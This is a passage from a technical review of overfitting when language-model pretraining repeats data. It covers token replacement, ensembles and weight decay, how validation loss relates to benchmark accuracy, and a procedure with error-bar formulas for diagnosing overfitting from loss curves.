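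Shin and Kim also gave each run a learning-rate schedule matched to its length. With two epochs, replacement raised the minimum loss by 0.06 nats on both Korean and Japanese web text. When they chose the best length separately for each method, replacement lowered the minimum by 0.16 nats on Korean, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and by 0.08 nats on Japanese, where the result was more certain. Replacement therefore improves the best attainable model on this text, but the improvement is much smaller than the gap in loss at the end of an overlong run.

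### Changing the prediction task

Chen and colleagues tested replacement alongside several other changes to the training task. Masking replaces input tokens with a special blank. Reversal trains the model to predict half of the sequences from right to left. Offset prediction sometimes trains the model to predict a token up to five places ahead, either favouring near tokens or choosing all five distances equally often. Infilling moves the middle of a passage to the end, so the model predicts it after seeing what comes before and after. All evaluation used ordinary next-token prediction.

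| Training task | Lowest validation loss | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% masking | 3.910 | 28 |
| 15% replacement | 3.841 | 28 |
| 50% reversal | 3.910 | 32 |
| 50% infilling | 3.947 | 16 |
| Offsets up to 5, favouring near tokens | 3.870 | 60 |
| Offsets up to 5, equally often | 4.016 | 32 |
| 5% replacement, reversal and near offsets | 3.805 | 68 |
| 15% replacement, reversal and near offsets | 3.879 | 292 |
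| 15% masking, reversal and offsets up to 2 | 4.003 | 176 |

Delaying the best epoch doesn't necessarily improve the model. The combination in the last row delayed the minimum loss from epoch 16 to epoch 176 but lowered it by only 0.012 nats. Choosing each offset equally often doubled the best epoch without lowering the minimum. Infilling lowered the minimum by 0.07 nats without delaying it, and by epoch 40 its loss was above the baseline's. Chen and colleagues describe infilling as giving essentially no benefit, which is true of when the minimum occurs but not of how low it is.

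With reversal as a second task, the model reached its lowest loss at epoch 32, after reading each passage from left to right about 16 times, the same number as the baseline at its own minimum. The other 16 passes ran in the opposite direction and must have taught the model something that also helped ordinary prediction, since its loss was 0.105 nats lower than the baseline's. Training is slower, however, because after any given number of epochs the model has had only half as much practice at left-to-right prediction.

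The gains from all these tasks could be smaller with a better baseline, because Chen and colleagues used an unusually low weight decay and did not try raising it. After annealing, the best combination still had a lower loss than ordinary training, at 3.792 nats compared with 4.000.

Masked diffusion models take the idea much further. Training hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, and the model predicts them from the rest, on both sides. The hidden tokens change each epoch, so the same passage keeps giving the model new prediction problems. Ni and colleagues fitted a U-shaped law to such models. For a model with 85 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, it puts the turning point at roughly 400 epochs, compared with 9 for the ordinary model of Yang and colleagues. The law tends to overestimate the best number of epochs, but that bias is far too small to explain the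 whole difference.

When text hardly repeats, the variety is mostly a disadvantage. An ordinary model gets a training signal at every position, while a diffusion model gets one only at the hidden positions, which average about half of all positions if the hidden share varies evenly between none and all. The diffusion model also has to learn to predict each token from many different selections of the surrounding text, while an ordinary model uses only the text to the left. The diffusion model therefore tends to learn more slowly from each pass, and catches up only if there are enough passes for the ordinary model to stop learning anything useful. Chen and colleagues tried to bring the variety into ordinary training instead because, they say, diffusion models also need many steps to generate good text and handle variable lengths awkwardly.

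### Costs and gains compared

This table includes only improvements in the lowest or final annealed loss, with early stopping or tuned run lengths where the study allows. The studies use different text, vocabularies and baselines, so losses can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Extra cost | Loss without and with it | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, Lovelace and colleagues | None at equal compute, but worse for a single epoch | 3.14, 3.01 | 2.5B parameters, 500M tokens |
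| Ensemble of eight, Kim and colleagues | Eight models to train and run | 3.57, 3.32 | Five models of 1.4B, 1.6B tokens |
| Distilled ensemble, Kim and colleagues | Training the ensemble, generating text, then training on 33B tokens | 3.57, 3.36 | 300M parameters, 200M tokens |
| Self-distillation, Kim and colleagues | Training a teacher, generating text, then training on 13B tokens | 3.57, 3.43 | 300M parameters, 200M tokens |
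| Snapshots, Mandal and colleagues | Up to 128 snapshots to run | 3.048 (ordinary ensemble), 3.003 | 1.8B parameters, 100M tokens |
| 15% replacement, Chen and colleagues | About 1.75 times as many epochs | 4.000, 3.826 | 150M parameters, 75M tokens |
| Replacement, reversal and offsets, Chen and colleagues | About four times as many epochs | 4.000, 3.792 | 150M parameters, 75M tokens |

Strong weight decay is the easiest of these methods to try and is supported by the widest range of evidence. But it may not help a model that has already been fully pretrained. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, stronger decay didn't help, but repeating the text and averaging several models did.

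The benefit of token replacement may also shrink as models grow. On Korean web text, Shin and Kim found that it removed 53% of the rise for a model with 134 million parameters but only 35% for one with 336 million.

The gains in the table can't be added together, because several of the methods correct the same mistakes. Ensemble members do best with half the usual tuned weight decay, and distilled models with even less. But replacement still removed much of the rise when Shin and Kim combined it with stronger weight decay, so those two methods don't fully overlap.

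## Whether a higher validation loss means a less able model

Most of the studies so far judge a model by its validation loss, assuming that a lower loss means better answers and code. This assumption holds only partly when training text is repeated. Test scores can keep improving for many epochs after validation loss starts to rise. But when researchers compare training recipes, the model with the lower loss usually scores better too.

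### Loss and accuracy within one run

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary next-token model of one billion parameters for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested it on multiple-choice questions as training went on. The software computes the loss on the text of each option and takes the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write an answer.

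At the first test, soon after the first epoch, the correct options already had a clearly lower average loss than the wrong ones. Once the model began to overfit, the loss on both rose, but it rose faster on the wrong options, so the gap kept widening until the end of the run. The pattern was the same with in-domain and out-of-domain training text.

The score depends only on which option has the lowest loss. The losses in this example are invented, in nats per token:

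| Question | Correct option, early | Wrong option, early | Correct option, late | Wrong option, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The loss on every correct option rises by 0.5 nats, but the model now gets two questions right instead of one, because the probability of the wrong option in question 2 has fallen below that of the correct option.

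The widening gap is weaker evidence of ability than it looks. If repetition only made the model more confident, multiplying all the differences between its scores by 1.5, a gap of 0.4 nats between two possible next tokens would grow to 0.6, but the model would still rank them in the same order. Accuracy is better evidence, and in several of the group's runs it kept improving after validation loss had started rising. But some of the tests were very hard for models of this size. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, an ordinary model trained on one billion unique tokens scored only 29%, compared with 25% for guessing.

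The delay also appears when the model has to write its answer. Ni and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code. Its validation loss began to rise early, but its scores on programming problems typically declined later.

Overfitting does eventually lower benchmark scores. In runs of 96 epochs on one billion tokens, raising model size from one billion to eight billion parameters increased overfitting and lowered scores.

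### Overconfidence or lost knowledge

Ni and colleagues suggest, as a plausible explanation, that repetition makes the model overconfident about certain stretches of text, as in the earlier two-word example. They suppose that in tasks that involve writing, the overconfident mistakes fall mostly on tokens that matter little to the result.

A higher validation loss could mean only that the model is overconfident, in which case it has lost no useful knowledge and its probabilities just need to be made less extreme. It could also mean that memorised details have displaced general knowledge, in which case the model would rank the possible next words less well than before.

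Temperature scaling can tell them apart. It replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/τ), using the same temperature τ everywhere. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing their order. The researcher picks the τ that gives the lowest loss on one held-out text, then measures the loss on another. The invented models below answer ten questions with two options each:

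| Model | Correct answers | Probability given to the chosen option | Loss | Loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 6 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Late checkpoint, overconfident | 7 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Late checkpoint, knowledge lost | 5 | 0.95 | 1.52 | 0.69 |

Before rescaling, both late checkpoints have a higher loss than the early one. After rescaling, the overconfident checkpoint has the lowest loss of the three, while the one that has lost knowledge still has a higher loss than the early one.

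Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, ran this test on image classifiers trained for 100 epochs on data with some wrong labels. Overfitting was much worse in the loss than in the error rate. Temperature scaling realigned the two curves, and the best temperature rose during training, a sign of growing overconfidence.

With the noisiest labels, about 40% of them wrong, the error rate itself was lowest at around epoch 5. Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence but can't change which class ranks first, so overconfidence doesn't explain the later rise in error. When the weights of successive checkpoints were averaged, the resulting model's error kept falling until about epoch 50, while the ordinary model's error rose, so the later checkpoints must have contained something useful.

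Nobody seems to have published the same test for a language model pretrained on repeated text. It would take little compute, since it needs only saved checkpoints and some held-out text.

Shin and Kim's results on artificial text give a partial answer, although their paper doesn't include the following calculation. Their model's validation loss rose from about 5.3 to about 10 nats. A very high temperature would bring it down to 6.9 nats, the loss of a uniform guess, so softening the model's predictions could remove at least 3.1 of the 4.7 nats, or about two thirds of the rise. This calculation doesn't show how much of the remainder is lost knowledge, and real text may behave differently.

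The most direct measurement of confidence comes from fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters trained for increasing numbers of epochs on examples of step-by-step reasoning. Training loss approached zero and validation loss rose substantially, but accuracy on reasoning problems improved with every increase in epochs. Meanwhile the average entropy of the predictions on validation text fell. Entropy here is

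H = −Σ p ln p,

summed over the vocabulary at each position. It is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token.

Comparing the loss with the entropy of the model's predictions gives a quick check for overconfidence. If the next tokens occurred as often as the model predicted, the average loss would equal the average entropy. Loss minus entropy is also the slope of the loss with respect to 1/τ at τ = 1, where τ is the temperature. So when the loss is higher than the entropy, raising the temperature slightly above 1 would lower the loss. If the loss rises while the entropy falls, this difference is growing, which fits the overconfidence account well. But the result comes from fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already has broad knowledge, so it is only suggestive for pretraining.

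### Which tokens get worse

In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) continued training pretrained models on a small mathematical corpus, mixed with general text that hardly repeated. To see which tokens accounted for the rise in validation loss, they sorted the validation tokens by the probability the original model had assigned them.

Loss on the easiest half of the tokens quickly dropped close to zero and stayed there, even under heavy repetition. Loss on the hardest quarter fell at first, then rose markedly. The average loss understates the change on the affected tokens. If loss on the easiest half doesn't change, a rise of 0.1 nats in the average means a rise of 0.2 nats on the other half.

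Overconfidence would produce this pattern. Where the next token is nearly certain, a confident model is usually right and its loss is low. Where many tokens could follow, a confident guess is often wrong, and each mistake adds a lot to the loss. But lost knowledge would also show up mainly on the hard tokens, since predicting the easy ones takes so little knowledge. The breakdown therefore shows which tokens have higher loss, but not whether overconfidence or lost knowledge is the cause.

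In a worked solution that Wang and colleagues use as an illustration, the hard tokens often determine the direction of the reasoning, while the easy ones fill in routine steps. One example can't establish this in general, but it does raise doubt about the idea that overconfident mistakes fall on unimportant tokens.

In their results, accuracy on mathematical problems peaked at around 50 epochs and then dropped sharply as validation loss began to rise, which also makes a long delay between rising loss and falling accuracy less likely. This may be because one wrong token can ruin a long solution, whereas a multiple-choice test only requires the correct option to score highest. However, the models in the fine-tuning result above also had to reason in many steps, so that result is a counterexample to this explanation.

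### Comparing recipes

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that validation loss is a good guide to a model's ability. They chose all their recipes by validation loss and ran no benchmarks until the end of the project, so they could not have tuned the recipes to the benchmarks. They then tested their models on three sets of multiple-choice questions: PIQA, on everyday physical reasoning, and SciQ and ARC Easy, on school science.

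Models with lower loss generally made fewer errors. The best ensemble outperformed the best model trained with ordinary weight decay by more than 9% on average, and the best distilled model beat an ordinary model of the same size by about 7%. The next table gives some results for 300-million-parameter models.

| Model | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single ensemble member | 3.71 | 58.5% |
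| Self-distilled model | 3.43 | 60.5% |
| Ensemble of four | 3.37 | 62.5% |
| Model distilled from an ensemble | 3.36 | 62.2% |

The standard error of each average is about 0.7 percentage points, so the last two rows are effectively tied on accuracy as well as on loss.

Noise in benchmark scores can hide smaller differences in loss. The best single model of this size had a loss of 3.57, well below that of the more overfitted ensemble member in the table. But the two scored almost the same on ARC Easy, at 44.3% and 44.4%, and the ensemble member scored slightly higher on PIQA, with 63.0% against 61.8%. Each score has a standard error of about one point.

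Lovelace and colleagues tested their models on 19 tasks. Because small models often do little better than chance on multiple-choice questions, they reported bits per byte on the correct answers instead of accuracy. Their results contain 14 comparisons between two models trained with the same amount of text and compute. In ten of these, the model with the lower validation loss also had the lower average bits per byte across the tasks.

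In one of the four exceptions, on 500 million tokens, a 950-million-parameter model's validation loss was 0.055 nats lower than a 700-million-parameter model's, but it did slightly worse on the tasks (1.40 bits per byte against 1.38). Two of the other exceptions are close to the point where strong and ordinary weight decay should perform equally well.

The task averages are too noisy for such small differences to mean much. When the group retrained its 700-million-parameter model on 500 million tokens, validation loss barely changed, but the task average went from 1.30 to 1.36 bits per byte. Nearly 30% of that change came from one set of yes-or-no questions about scientific papers.

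Only three of the 14 differences are clearly larger than the change between those two runs, and in all three the model with the lower validation loss did better. The largest difference was with 250 million tokens at the highest compute, where strong weight decay lowered validation loss by 0.13 nats and the task average from 1.52 to 1.36.

This agreement is less informative than agreement with accuracy would be, because bits per byte on a correct answer is itself a form of cross-entropy. In the 64-epoch run of Ni and colleagues, the loss on correct answers rose even as the model ranked them further ahead of the wrong ones, so the model would have seemed to be getting worse if measured in bits per byte.

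### Why both results can hold

The two sets of results come from different comparisons. Within one run, a later checkpoint has learned more from the text but has also become more confident, and its loss can rise if the added confidence raises the loss more than the learning lowers it. Comparisons between recipes usually use a well-chosen number of epochs for each, which limits overconfidence, so the remaining difference in loss probably reflects mostly how much each model has learned.

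Kim and colleagues found both patterns in the same set of experiments. When they varied the number of epochs, benchmark scores began to worsen at about twice as many epochs as validation loss did. Stronger weight decay delayed both turning points and improved the best result on both measures. A developer who relied on validation loss would therefore have chosen the right weight decay but trained for somewhat too few epochs to get the best benchmark scores. The factor of two is rough because it is the gap between one epoch count the group tested and the next.

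These were all finished runs with annealed learning rates, so the delay isn't peculiar to checkpoints from the middle of a run.

Validation loss can also mislead in comparisons between recipes. Ni and colleagues trained models for 96 epochs on a billion tokens of low-, medium- or high-quality web text. Benchmark scores improved with quality, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss. They attribute this to overconfidence. A simpler explanation is that the medium-quality text may have been the most similar to the validation text, which came from C4, a different web collection.

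Wang and colleagues' results are harder to explain away. Their method hides some of the more predictable input tokens during training, and the maximum share it can hide rises over the run.

| Maximum share hidden | Best epoch | Lowest validation loss | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0.704 | 44.3% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.692 | 44.9% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.689 | 44.9% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.680 | 43.8% |
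| 0.4 | After 125 | 0.670 | 42.7% |

Each increase in the share masked lowered the minimum loss, but accuracy peaked at a share of 0.05 to 0.1 and then fell below that of the ordinary model. These are the lowest losses of each run, so a rise in loss after the best epoch can't explain the drop in accuracy. Perhaps heavy masking improves predictions on mathematical text in general while weakening something needed to solve problems, but the experiment doesn't test this. The differences in accuracy are small, and the paper gives no standard errors for them.

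### Choosing a measure

Validation loss is the better measure for comparing recipes on small models, provided that the training and validation text stay the same. It averages over many tokens, so it can show differences too small to appear on a benchmark of a few thousand questions. It is also the right measure when the probabilities themselves matter, because overconfidence is then a defect. Examples include sampling text from the model without adjusting the temperature and using the model to estimate how unusual a document is.

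If a model will answer questions or write code, its developer should choose between checkpoints by testing them on held-out tasks of that kind. The developer needs to keep checkpoints from well after validation loss reaches its minimum, up to at least twice that number of epochs, or the best one may be lost. To confirm a difference of a point or two, the developer needs several seeds or a larger set of questions.

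Validation loss after temperature scaling can show whether a rise in ordinary validation loss comes from overconfidence that a single temperature can correct. If the rescaled loss keeps falling while the ordinary loss rises, the model is still learning something general from its repeated text. If both rise, uniform overconfidence isn't the only cause. The model may have lost knowledge, or it may be overconfident on only some kinds of text, which one temperature for all tokens can't fix.

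## How to diagnose overfitting from the two curves

A small rise in validation loss can mark the start of overfitting, but it can also come from a change in the validation text, a disturbance at the start of an epoch, or chance. To tell these causes apart, a developer has to plan the measurements before training starts, because the curves that training software usually logs don't contain enough information.

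### The procedure

These steps suit a run with a constant learning rate, which is the easiest kind to stop early.

```
before training:
    remove near-duplicates from the whole corpus
    split it by document into train, validation and test
    sample = random documents from train, as many tokens as validation

four times per epoch:
    switch dropout off
    score every document in validation and in sample
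    switch dropout on
    save the checkpoint and the loss of each document

stop when validation loss has reached no new low
    for one full epoch and at least five evaluations

after stopping:
    anneal from the best checkpoint and from a few earlier ones
    keep the finished model with the lowest validation loss
    score that model on test, once
```

The validation text and the sample of training documents stay the same for the whole run. At each checkpoint, the software scores both with the same saved parameters and context length, and with dropout off, so the difference between the two losses is the generalisation gap at that checkpoint. Saving each document's loss as well as the average takes little space and lets the developer calculate error bars and separate the losses by source later.

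Evaluating the model on a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, because evaluation doesn't require computing parameter updates. With 4 million tokens in each of the two evaluation sets, four evaluations per epoch add about 11% to the training computation if the training set has 100 million tokens, but only about 1% if it has a billion.

Evaluating less often makes the estimate of the best epoch less precise. When Yang and colleagues varied the corpus size, they evaluated every 76 updates, which was ten times per epoch on 100 million tokens but only once per epoch on 10 million. On the smallest corpus, they could therefore place each run's best epoch only to the nearest whole number. They scored 10 million validation tokens at each evaluation. Kim and colleagues used the same 4 million validation tokens in all their experiments.

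### Keeping copies out of the validation text

Training software usually cuts text into windows of fixed length. If a developer assigns these windows to training and validation at random, one half of an article can end up in the training set and the other half in the validation set. A model that has memorised the names and figures in the training half will then predict the validation half unusually well. Assigning each document as a whole to one set avoids this.

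Copied documents are harder to deal with. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that 4.6% of C4's validation examples had near-duplicates in its training text. For RealNews, a collection of news articles, the figure was 14.4%. The creators of both collections had already removed some duplicates. One 61-word passage about wedding design appeared 61,036 times in C4's training text and 61 times in its validation text.

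Models do much better on validation examples that have near-duplicates in the training text. Transformer-XL, trained on single sentences of news, had a loss of 2.31 nats (perplexity 10.1) on these examples and 3.16 nats (perplexity 23.6) on unique ones. The official validation set contains both kinds, and its loss is 0.08 nats lower than the loss on unique examples alone.

Copies of validation text in the training data can also hide overfitting, because the loss on them keeps falling as the model memorises them. Suppose 5% of the validation tokens have such copies. If the loss on those tokens falls by 2 nats, this lowers the average loss by 0.1 nats, enough to cancel a rise of about 0.105 nats on the other 95%. Lee and colleagues warn that the overlap biases developers towards choosing models and settings that overfit.

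Exact matching misses many copies, since they often differ in a date or a place name. To find near-duplicates, Lee and colleagues represented each document by its short overlapping sequences of text. They measured the overlap between two documents as the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing every pair this way would take too long, so they used MinHash, a method that summarises each document in 9,000 numbers, arranged in 450 groups of 20. The software flags a pair of documents if at least one group matches completely. For an overlap of s, the probability of this is

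1 − (1 − s^20)^450,

which is 99.5% at an overlap of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and almost zero at 0.5. A slower comparison of the full texts then confirms or rejects each flagged pair.

*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) recommends removing duplicates before splitting the corpus. This order also keeps the training and validation sets similar. If a developer splits first and then deletes every validation document with a match in training, the remaining validation text is unusually original and therefore harder to predict, so the gap between training and validation loss starts above zero for a reason unrelated to overfitting. When the split already exists, the developer can remove the training copy and keep the validation copy, as Lee and colleagues did.

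The developer can test the split early in the first epoch, before the model has trained on most of the sampled documents. The two losses should then agree to within their error bars. If they don't, the difference measures how much harder one set of text is than the other, and the developer can subtract it from later gaps.

### Why the logged training loss misleads

After the first epoch, the logged training loss is a poor measure of how closely a checkpoint fits its corpus. An average over the epoch combines losses from many versions of the model, and each batch is scored before the model updates on it in that epoch. In the invented 20-epoch run described earlier, training loss fell by nearly 0.06 nats per epoch towards the end, so the logged average could make the gap between training and validation loss look several hundredths of a nat too small. Dropout also makes the gap look smaller,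 because it is active while the software records the training loss.

Smoothing the training loss adds a further delay. Muennighoff and colleagues plotted it as a moving average in which each new value has a weight of 0.001, so the plotted curve lags by about 1,000 updates. This matters little if an epoch takes many thousands of updates. On the smallest corpus of Yang and colleagues, where an epoch takes 76 updates, the same smoothing would cause a lag of about 13 epochs.

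The logged loss also tends to drop at the start of an epoch, partly because of ordinary memorisation. At the end of epoch 2, the model trains on data it has seen once before, and at the start of epoch 3, it trains on data it has seen twice before.

Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, describe a less obvious pattern in which the training loss drops sharply at the start of each epoch and then rises slowly until the next, while trending downward overall. They reproduced it by training small BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, on Wikipedia text. The pattern nearly vanished when they stopped reshuffling the text between epochs, and disappeared entirely when they drew every batch at random from the whole corpus.

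Reshuffling may have this effect because it changes how long ago each passage last appeared. At a fraction x of the way through an epoch, the passages in the current batch last appeared x + ½ epochs ago on average, so the gap grows from half an epoch at the start to one and a half at the end. If the model partly forgets a passage between appearances, the loss will be lowest at the start of the epoch. With a fixed order, the gap is always one epoch, so forgetting would not cause this pattern.

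Liu and Ma give a related explanation, in which some passages return almost immediately after a reshuffle, but they also trace the pattern to the Adam optimiser. The sawtooth was stronger in larger models and when they shortened the period over which Adam averages squared gradients. They conclude that the sawtooth isn't necessarily a sign of overfitting, so a developer who sees it should check the validation loss before changing anything.

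### How much a loss can vary by chance

Chance can affect the validation loss noticeably even when the validation set has several million tokens, because tokens in the same document aren't independent. If an article's subject is difficult for the model, its loss will be high on many of the article's tokens. If each document has 1,000 tokens and the correlation between their losses is only 0.01, the true standard error of the average loss is about 3.3 times what you would get by treating the tokens as independent.

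Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, saw an effect of this size in a reading test called DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. Grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller's formulas also apply to validation loss, with documents as the groups. Suppose document c has m_c tokens and its average loss changes by d_c between two checkpoints. With M tokens in all, the change in validation loss is

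Δ = (1/M)·Σ m_c·d_c,

and its standard error is

SE = (1/M)·√[Σ m_c²·(d_c − Δ)²].

This invented example has five documents and 5,000 tokens:

| Document | Tokens | Loss at epoch 8 | Loss at epoch 10 | Change, d_c | m_c·(d_c − Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.20 | 3.26 | +0.06 | +26 |
| 2 | 500 | 4.10 | 4.12 | +0.02 | −7 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2.70 | 2.74 | +0.04 | +12 |
| 4 | 500 | 3.60 | 3.58 | −0.02 | −27 |
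| 5 | 1,000 | 3.90 | 3.93 | +0.03 | −4 |

The average change is +0.034 nats. The squares in the last column add up to 1,614, so the standard error is √1,614/5,000, or 0.008 nats. The rise is about four times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance, although five documents are too few for a reliable estimate.

This calculation is a paired comparison, because it uses the change in loss on each document. An unpaired comparison calculates a standard error for each checkpoint's average loss and combines the two. Here that gives 0.39 nats, nearly 50 times the paired standard error, because losses differ far more between documents than the loss on any one document changes between checkpoints. With 5,000 similar documents, the paired standard error would be 0.00025 nats and the unpaired one 0.012 nats.

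Resampling gives a similar answer without the formula. The developer draws documents at random with replacement, recalculates the average change, repeats this many times and takes the standard deviation of the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole groups of related questions in the same way. It also cites work by Messing that found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

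A paired comparison requires the same text at each evaluation. During training, Muennighoff and colleagues scored their 8.7-billion-parameter models on 2.1 million tokens at a time and used different text at each evaluation. If those documents varied as much as the ones in the table, two evaluations of an unchanged model would typically differ by about 0.02 nats. The smaller models were scored on 105 million tokens per evaluation, which would reduce the difference to less than 0.003 nats.

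Models with the same compute budget shared the same text at each evaluation, so comparing them at a given update was still fair, but noise affected the shape of each curve. The group smoothed the curves of the 8.7-billion-parameter models, which reduces the noise but makes any real turn appear five or six evaluations late. They measured the final losses on a fixed set of 210 million tokens.

The generalisation gap is noisier than the change in validation loss between two checkpoints, because training and validation documents can't be paired. The growth of the gap between two checkpoints is more precise than the gap at either one, because a developer can compare losses on the same training and validation documents at both.

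A small standard error shows that this particular model got worse on this kind of text, but another run of the same recipe could still turn out differently. The five runs by Kim and colleagues, which varied both the starting parameters and the order of the text, had a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats. It was 0.0076 when they changed only the starting parameters and 0.0072 when they changed only the order, so fixing one of the two removes little of the variation.

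With a standard deviation of 0.008 nats, the difference between two recipes has a standard error of 0.011 nats if each is run once and 0.005 nats if each is run five times. A difference of 0.01 nats between two single runs is therefore no evidence that one recipe is better. These figures are rough because a standard deviation estimated from five models is uncertain by about a third. The variation can be much larger on very small corpora, as it was in Shin and Kim's runs on Korean text.

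### The decision to stop Galactica

The 120-billion-parameter Galactica model shows how hard a small rise in loss is to interpret. Its developers stopped training when the loss rose at the start of the fifth epoch, although it had recovered from earlier disturbances. By then the model had processed 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 epochs of a 106-billion-token corpus, with dropout and weight decay both set to 0.1. Muennighoff and colleagues, who saw similar rises pass in their own models, think the loss would have recovered again.

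Two other results in *Galactica* make lasting overfitting doubtful. The final rise appeared in every source of text at once, but sources that differ in size and style would probably start to overfit at different times. Scores on 57 BIG-bench tasks, most of them unrelated to science, showed no sign of overfitting after four epochs.

But the earlier recoveries don't prove that the last rise would have passed. The disturbances had grown stronger with each epoch, and the model had only 0.9 unique tokens per parameter, a ratio at which much smaller models do overfit after enough epochs. Finishing the fifth epoch would have helped settle the question. It would have taken another 80 billion tokens, or 18% more training, and the developers could have gone back to the saved checkpoint if the loss had kept rising.

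Muennighoff and colleagues also argue that the model was too large. According to their scaling law, the best use of the same compute would have been a 40-billion-parameter model trained for 12.75 epochs. This estimate is weaker evidence than the temporary rises, because they fitted the law to general web text and Lovelace and colleagues later found that its borrowed constants fit poorly.

### What different patterns mean

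All but the last two rows of the table apply when both losses are measured by running saved checkpoints on fixed text. In the last two rows, a faulty measurement is one of the likely causes.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Both losses fall | The model is still underfitting | Continue training; a run on fresh text shows what repetition already costs |
| Both are flat | The updates are too large to settle, the learning rate is too low, or the model is too small | Anneal from the latest checkpoint; if that doesn't help, try a higher learning rate, then a larger model |
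| The gap grows but validation loss doesn't rise | Ordinary memorisation, or training text that is easier than the validation text | Compare the gap with its value early in the first epoch |
| Training loss falls and validation loss rises | Overfitting, or a temporary rise at the start of an epoch | Continue for a full epoch, then try fresh text or stronger weight decay |
| Both rise | A learning rate that is too high, a numerical fault or corrupted text | Go back to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate; inspect the recent batches |
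| Validation loss jumps suddenly | A new epoch, different validation text, a faulty restart or one very large update | Score the checkpoints before and after the jump on the same text, then continue for an epoch |
| Validation loss is below training loss | A logged training loss, active dropout, easier validation text or copies of training text | Score both sets again with dropout off, then search for copies |

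When training loss falls and validation loss rises, the best test is a second run on text that never repeats, with the same model, batch size and learning-rate schedule. The two runs should be compared after equal numbers of updates. If validation loss rises only in the run with repeated text, repetition is the cause. If it rises in both, something else is the cause, perhaps the learning rate.

Developers usually repeat text because they have no more of it. They can still run a smaller version of the test by training one model for a single epoch on the whole corpus and another for ten epochs on a random tenth of it, so that both runs take the same number of updates. The comparison shows how the training recipe responds to repetition, though a model trained for many epochs on the full corpus will probably start to overfit at a different epoch.

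Stronger weight decay is another test, and it needs no extra text. If overfitting caused the rise, stronger decay should shrink it and lower the finished model's loss. The runs have to finish before they are compared, because strong decay makes a model look worse until late in training. Kim and colleagues saw this even when they raised only the weight decay and left the other settings at the values that worked best with ordinary decay.

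Plotting a separate loss curve for each source can reveal overfitting that the average hides. If a source makes up 5% of the validation text and its loss rises by 0.4 nats while the loss on everything else falls by 0.03, the average still falls by almost 0.01. When a run repeats only part of its corpus, the sample of training documents should include a separate group of repeated documents, because partial repetition can do harm without raising validation loss.

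### When to stop and which checkpoint to keep

The stopping rule waits for at least one full epoch because temporary rises tend to occur at epoch boundaries. It also requires five evaluations because five were nearly always enough to find the true minimum in Shin and Kim's simulations of early stopping. An improvement should count as a new low only if it is larger than about two paired standard errors. Otherwise, tiny changes in a flat curve could keep the run going indefinitely.

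This rule would miss a second descent like the one Muennighoff and colleagues saw after 200 epochs. That matters little, since their best model on that corpus came from a much shorter run. Developers who care mainly about benchmark scores have a better reason to continue training, because those scores can keep improving after validation loss starts to rise.

The lowest point on a constant-rate curve isn't necessarily the best place to start annealing. Annealing trains the model on more repeated text, and lowering the learning rate can make overfitting start earlier, so it makes sense to try some earlier checkpoints too. For example, a 16-epoch run with two-epoch anneals from epochs 4, 8, 12 and 16 takes 24 epochs in total, compared with 48 for separate runs of 6, 10, 14 and 18 epochs.

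This saving isn't available with a cosine schedule, because it ties the learning rate to the planned length of the run. The developer has to train separate runs of different lengths and compare their final losses.

The validation loss of the chosen model is likely to be slightly too low, whichever method the developer uses to choose it. Suppose ten models are equally good and the errors in their measured losses are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.005 nats. The lowest measured loss will be about 0.008 nats below the true value on average. The bias is usually smaller for checkpoints of one run evaluated on fixed text, because their errors are similar. It can be larger after a search over many learning rates, epoch counts and weight decays.

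The test set gives an estimate without this bias only if it plays no part in the choice. It needs the same protection from copied documents as the validation set. If the developer changes the recipe because of a disappointing test result, the test set has become a second validation set, and the next model needs a new test set. The same applies to benchmarks used to choose a checkpoint.

Holding out both a validation set and a test set leaves less text for training, which matters when text is scarce. According to the trend that Yang and colleagues fitted, keeping 8 million of 100 million tokens out of training raises the loss of their 85-million-parameter model by about 0.04 nats. If half of the held-out text is for validation, the developer can undo about half of that increase by retraining on the training and validation text together, with the settings and number of epochs already chosen.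 The final run then has no validation curve, but the developer can still use the test set to check whether something went wrong.
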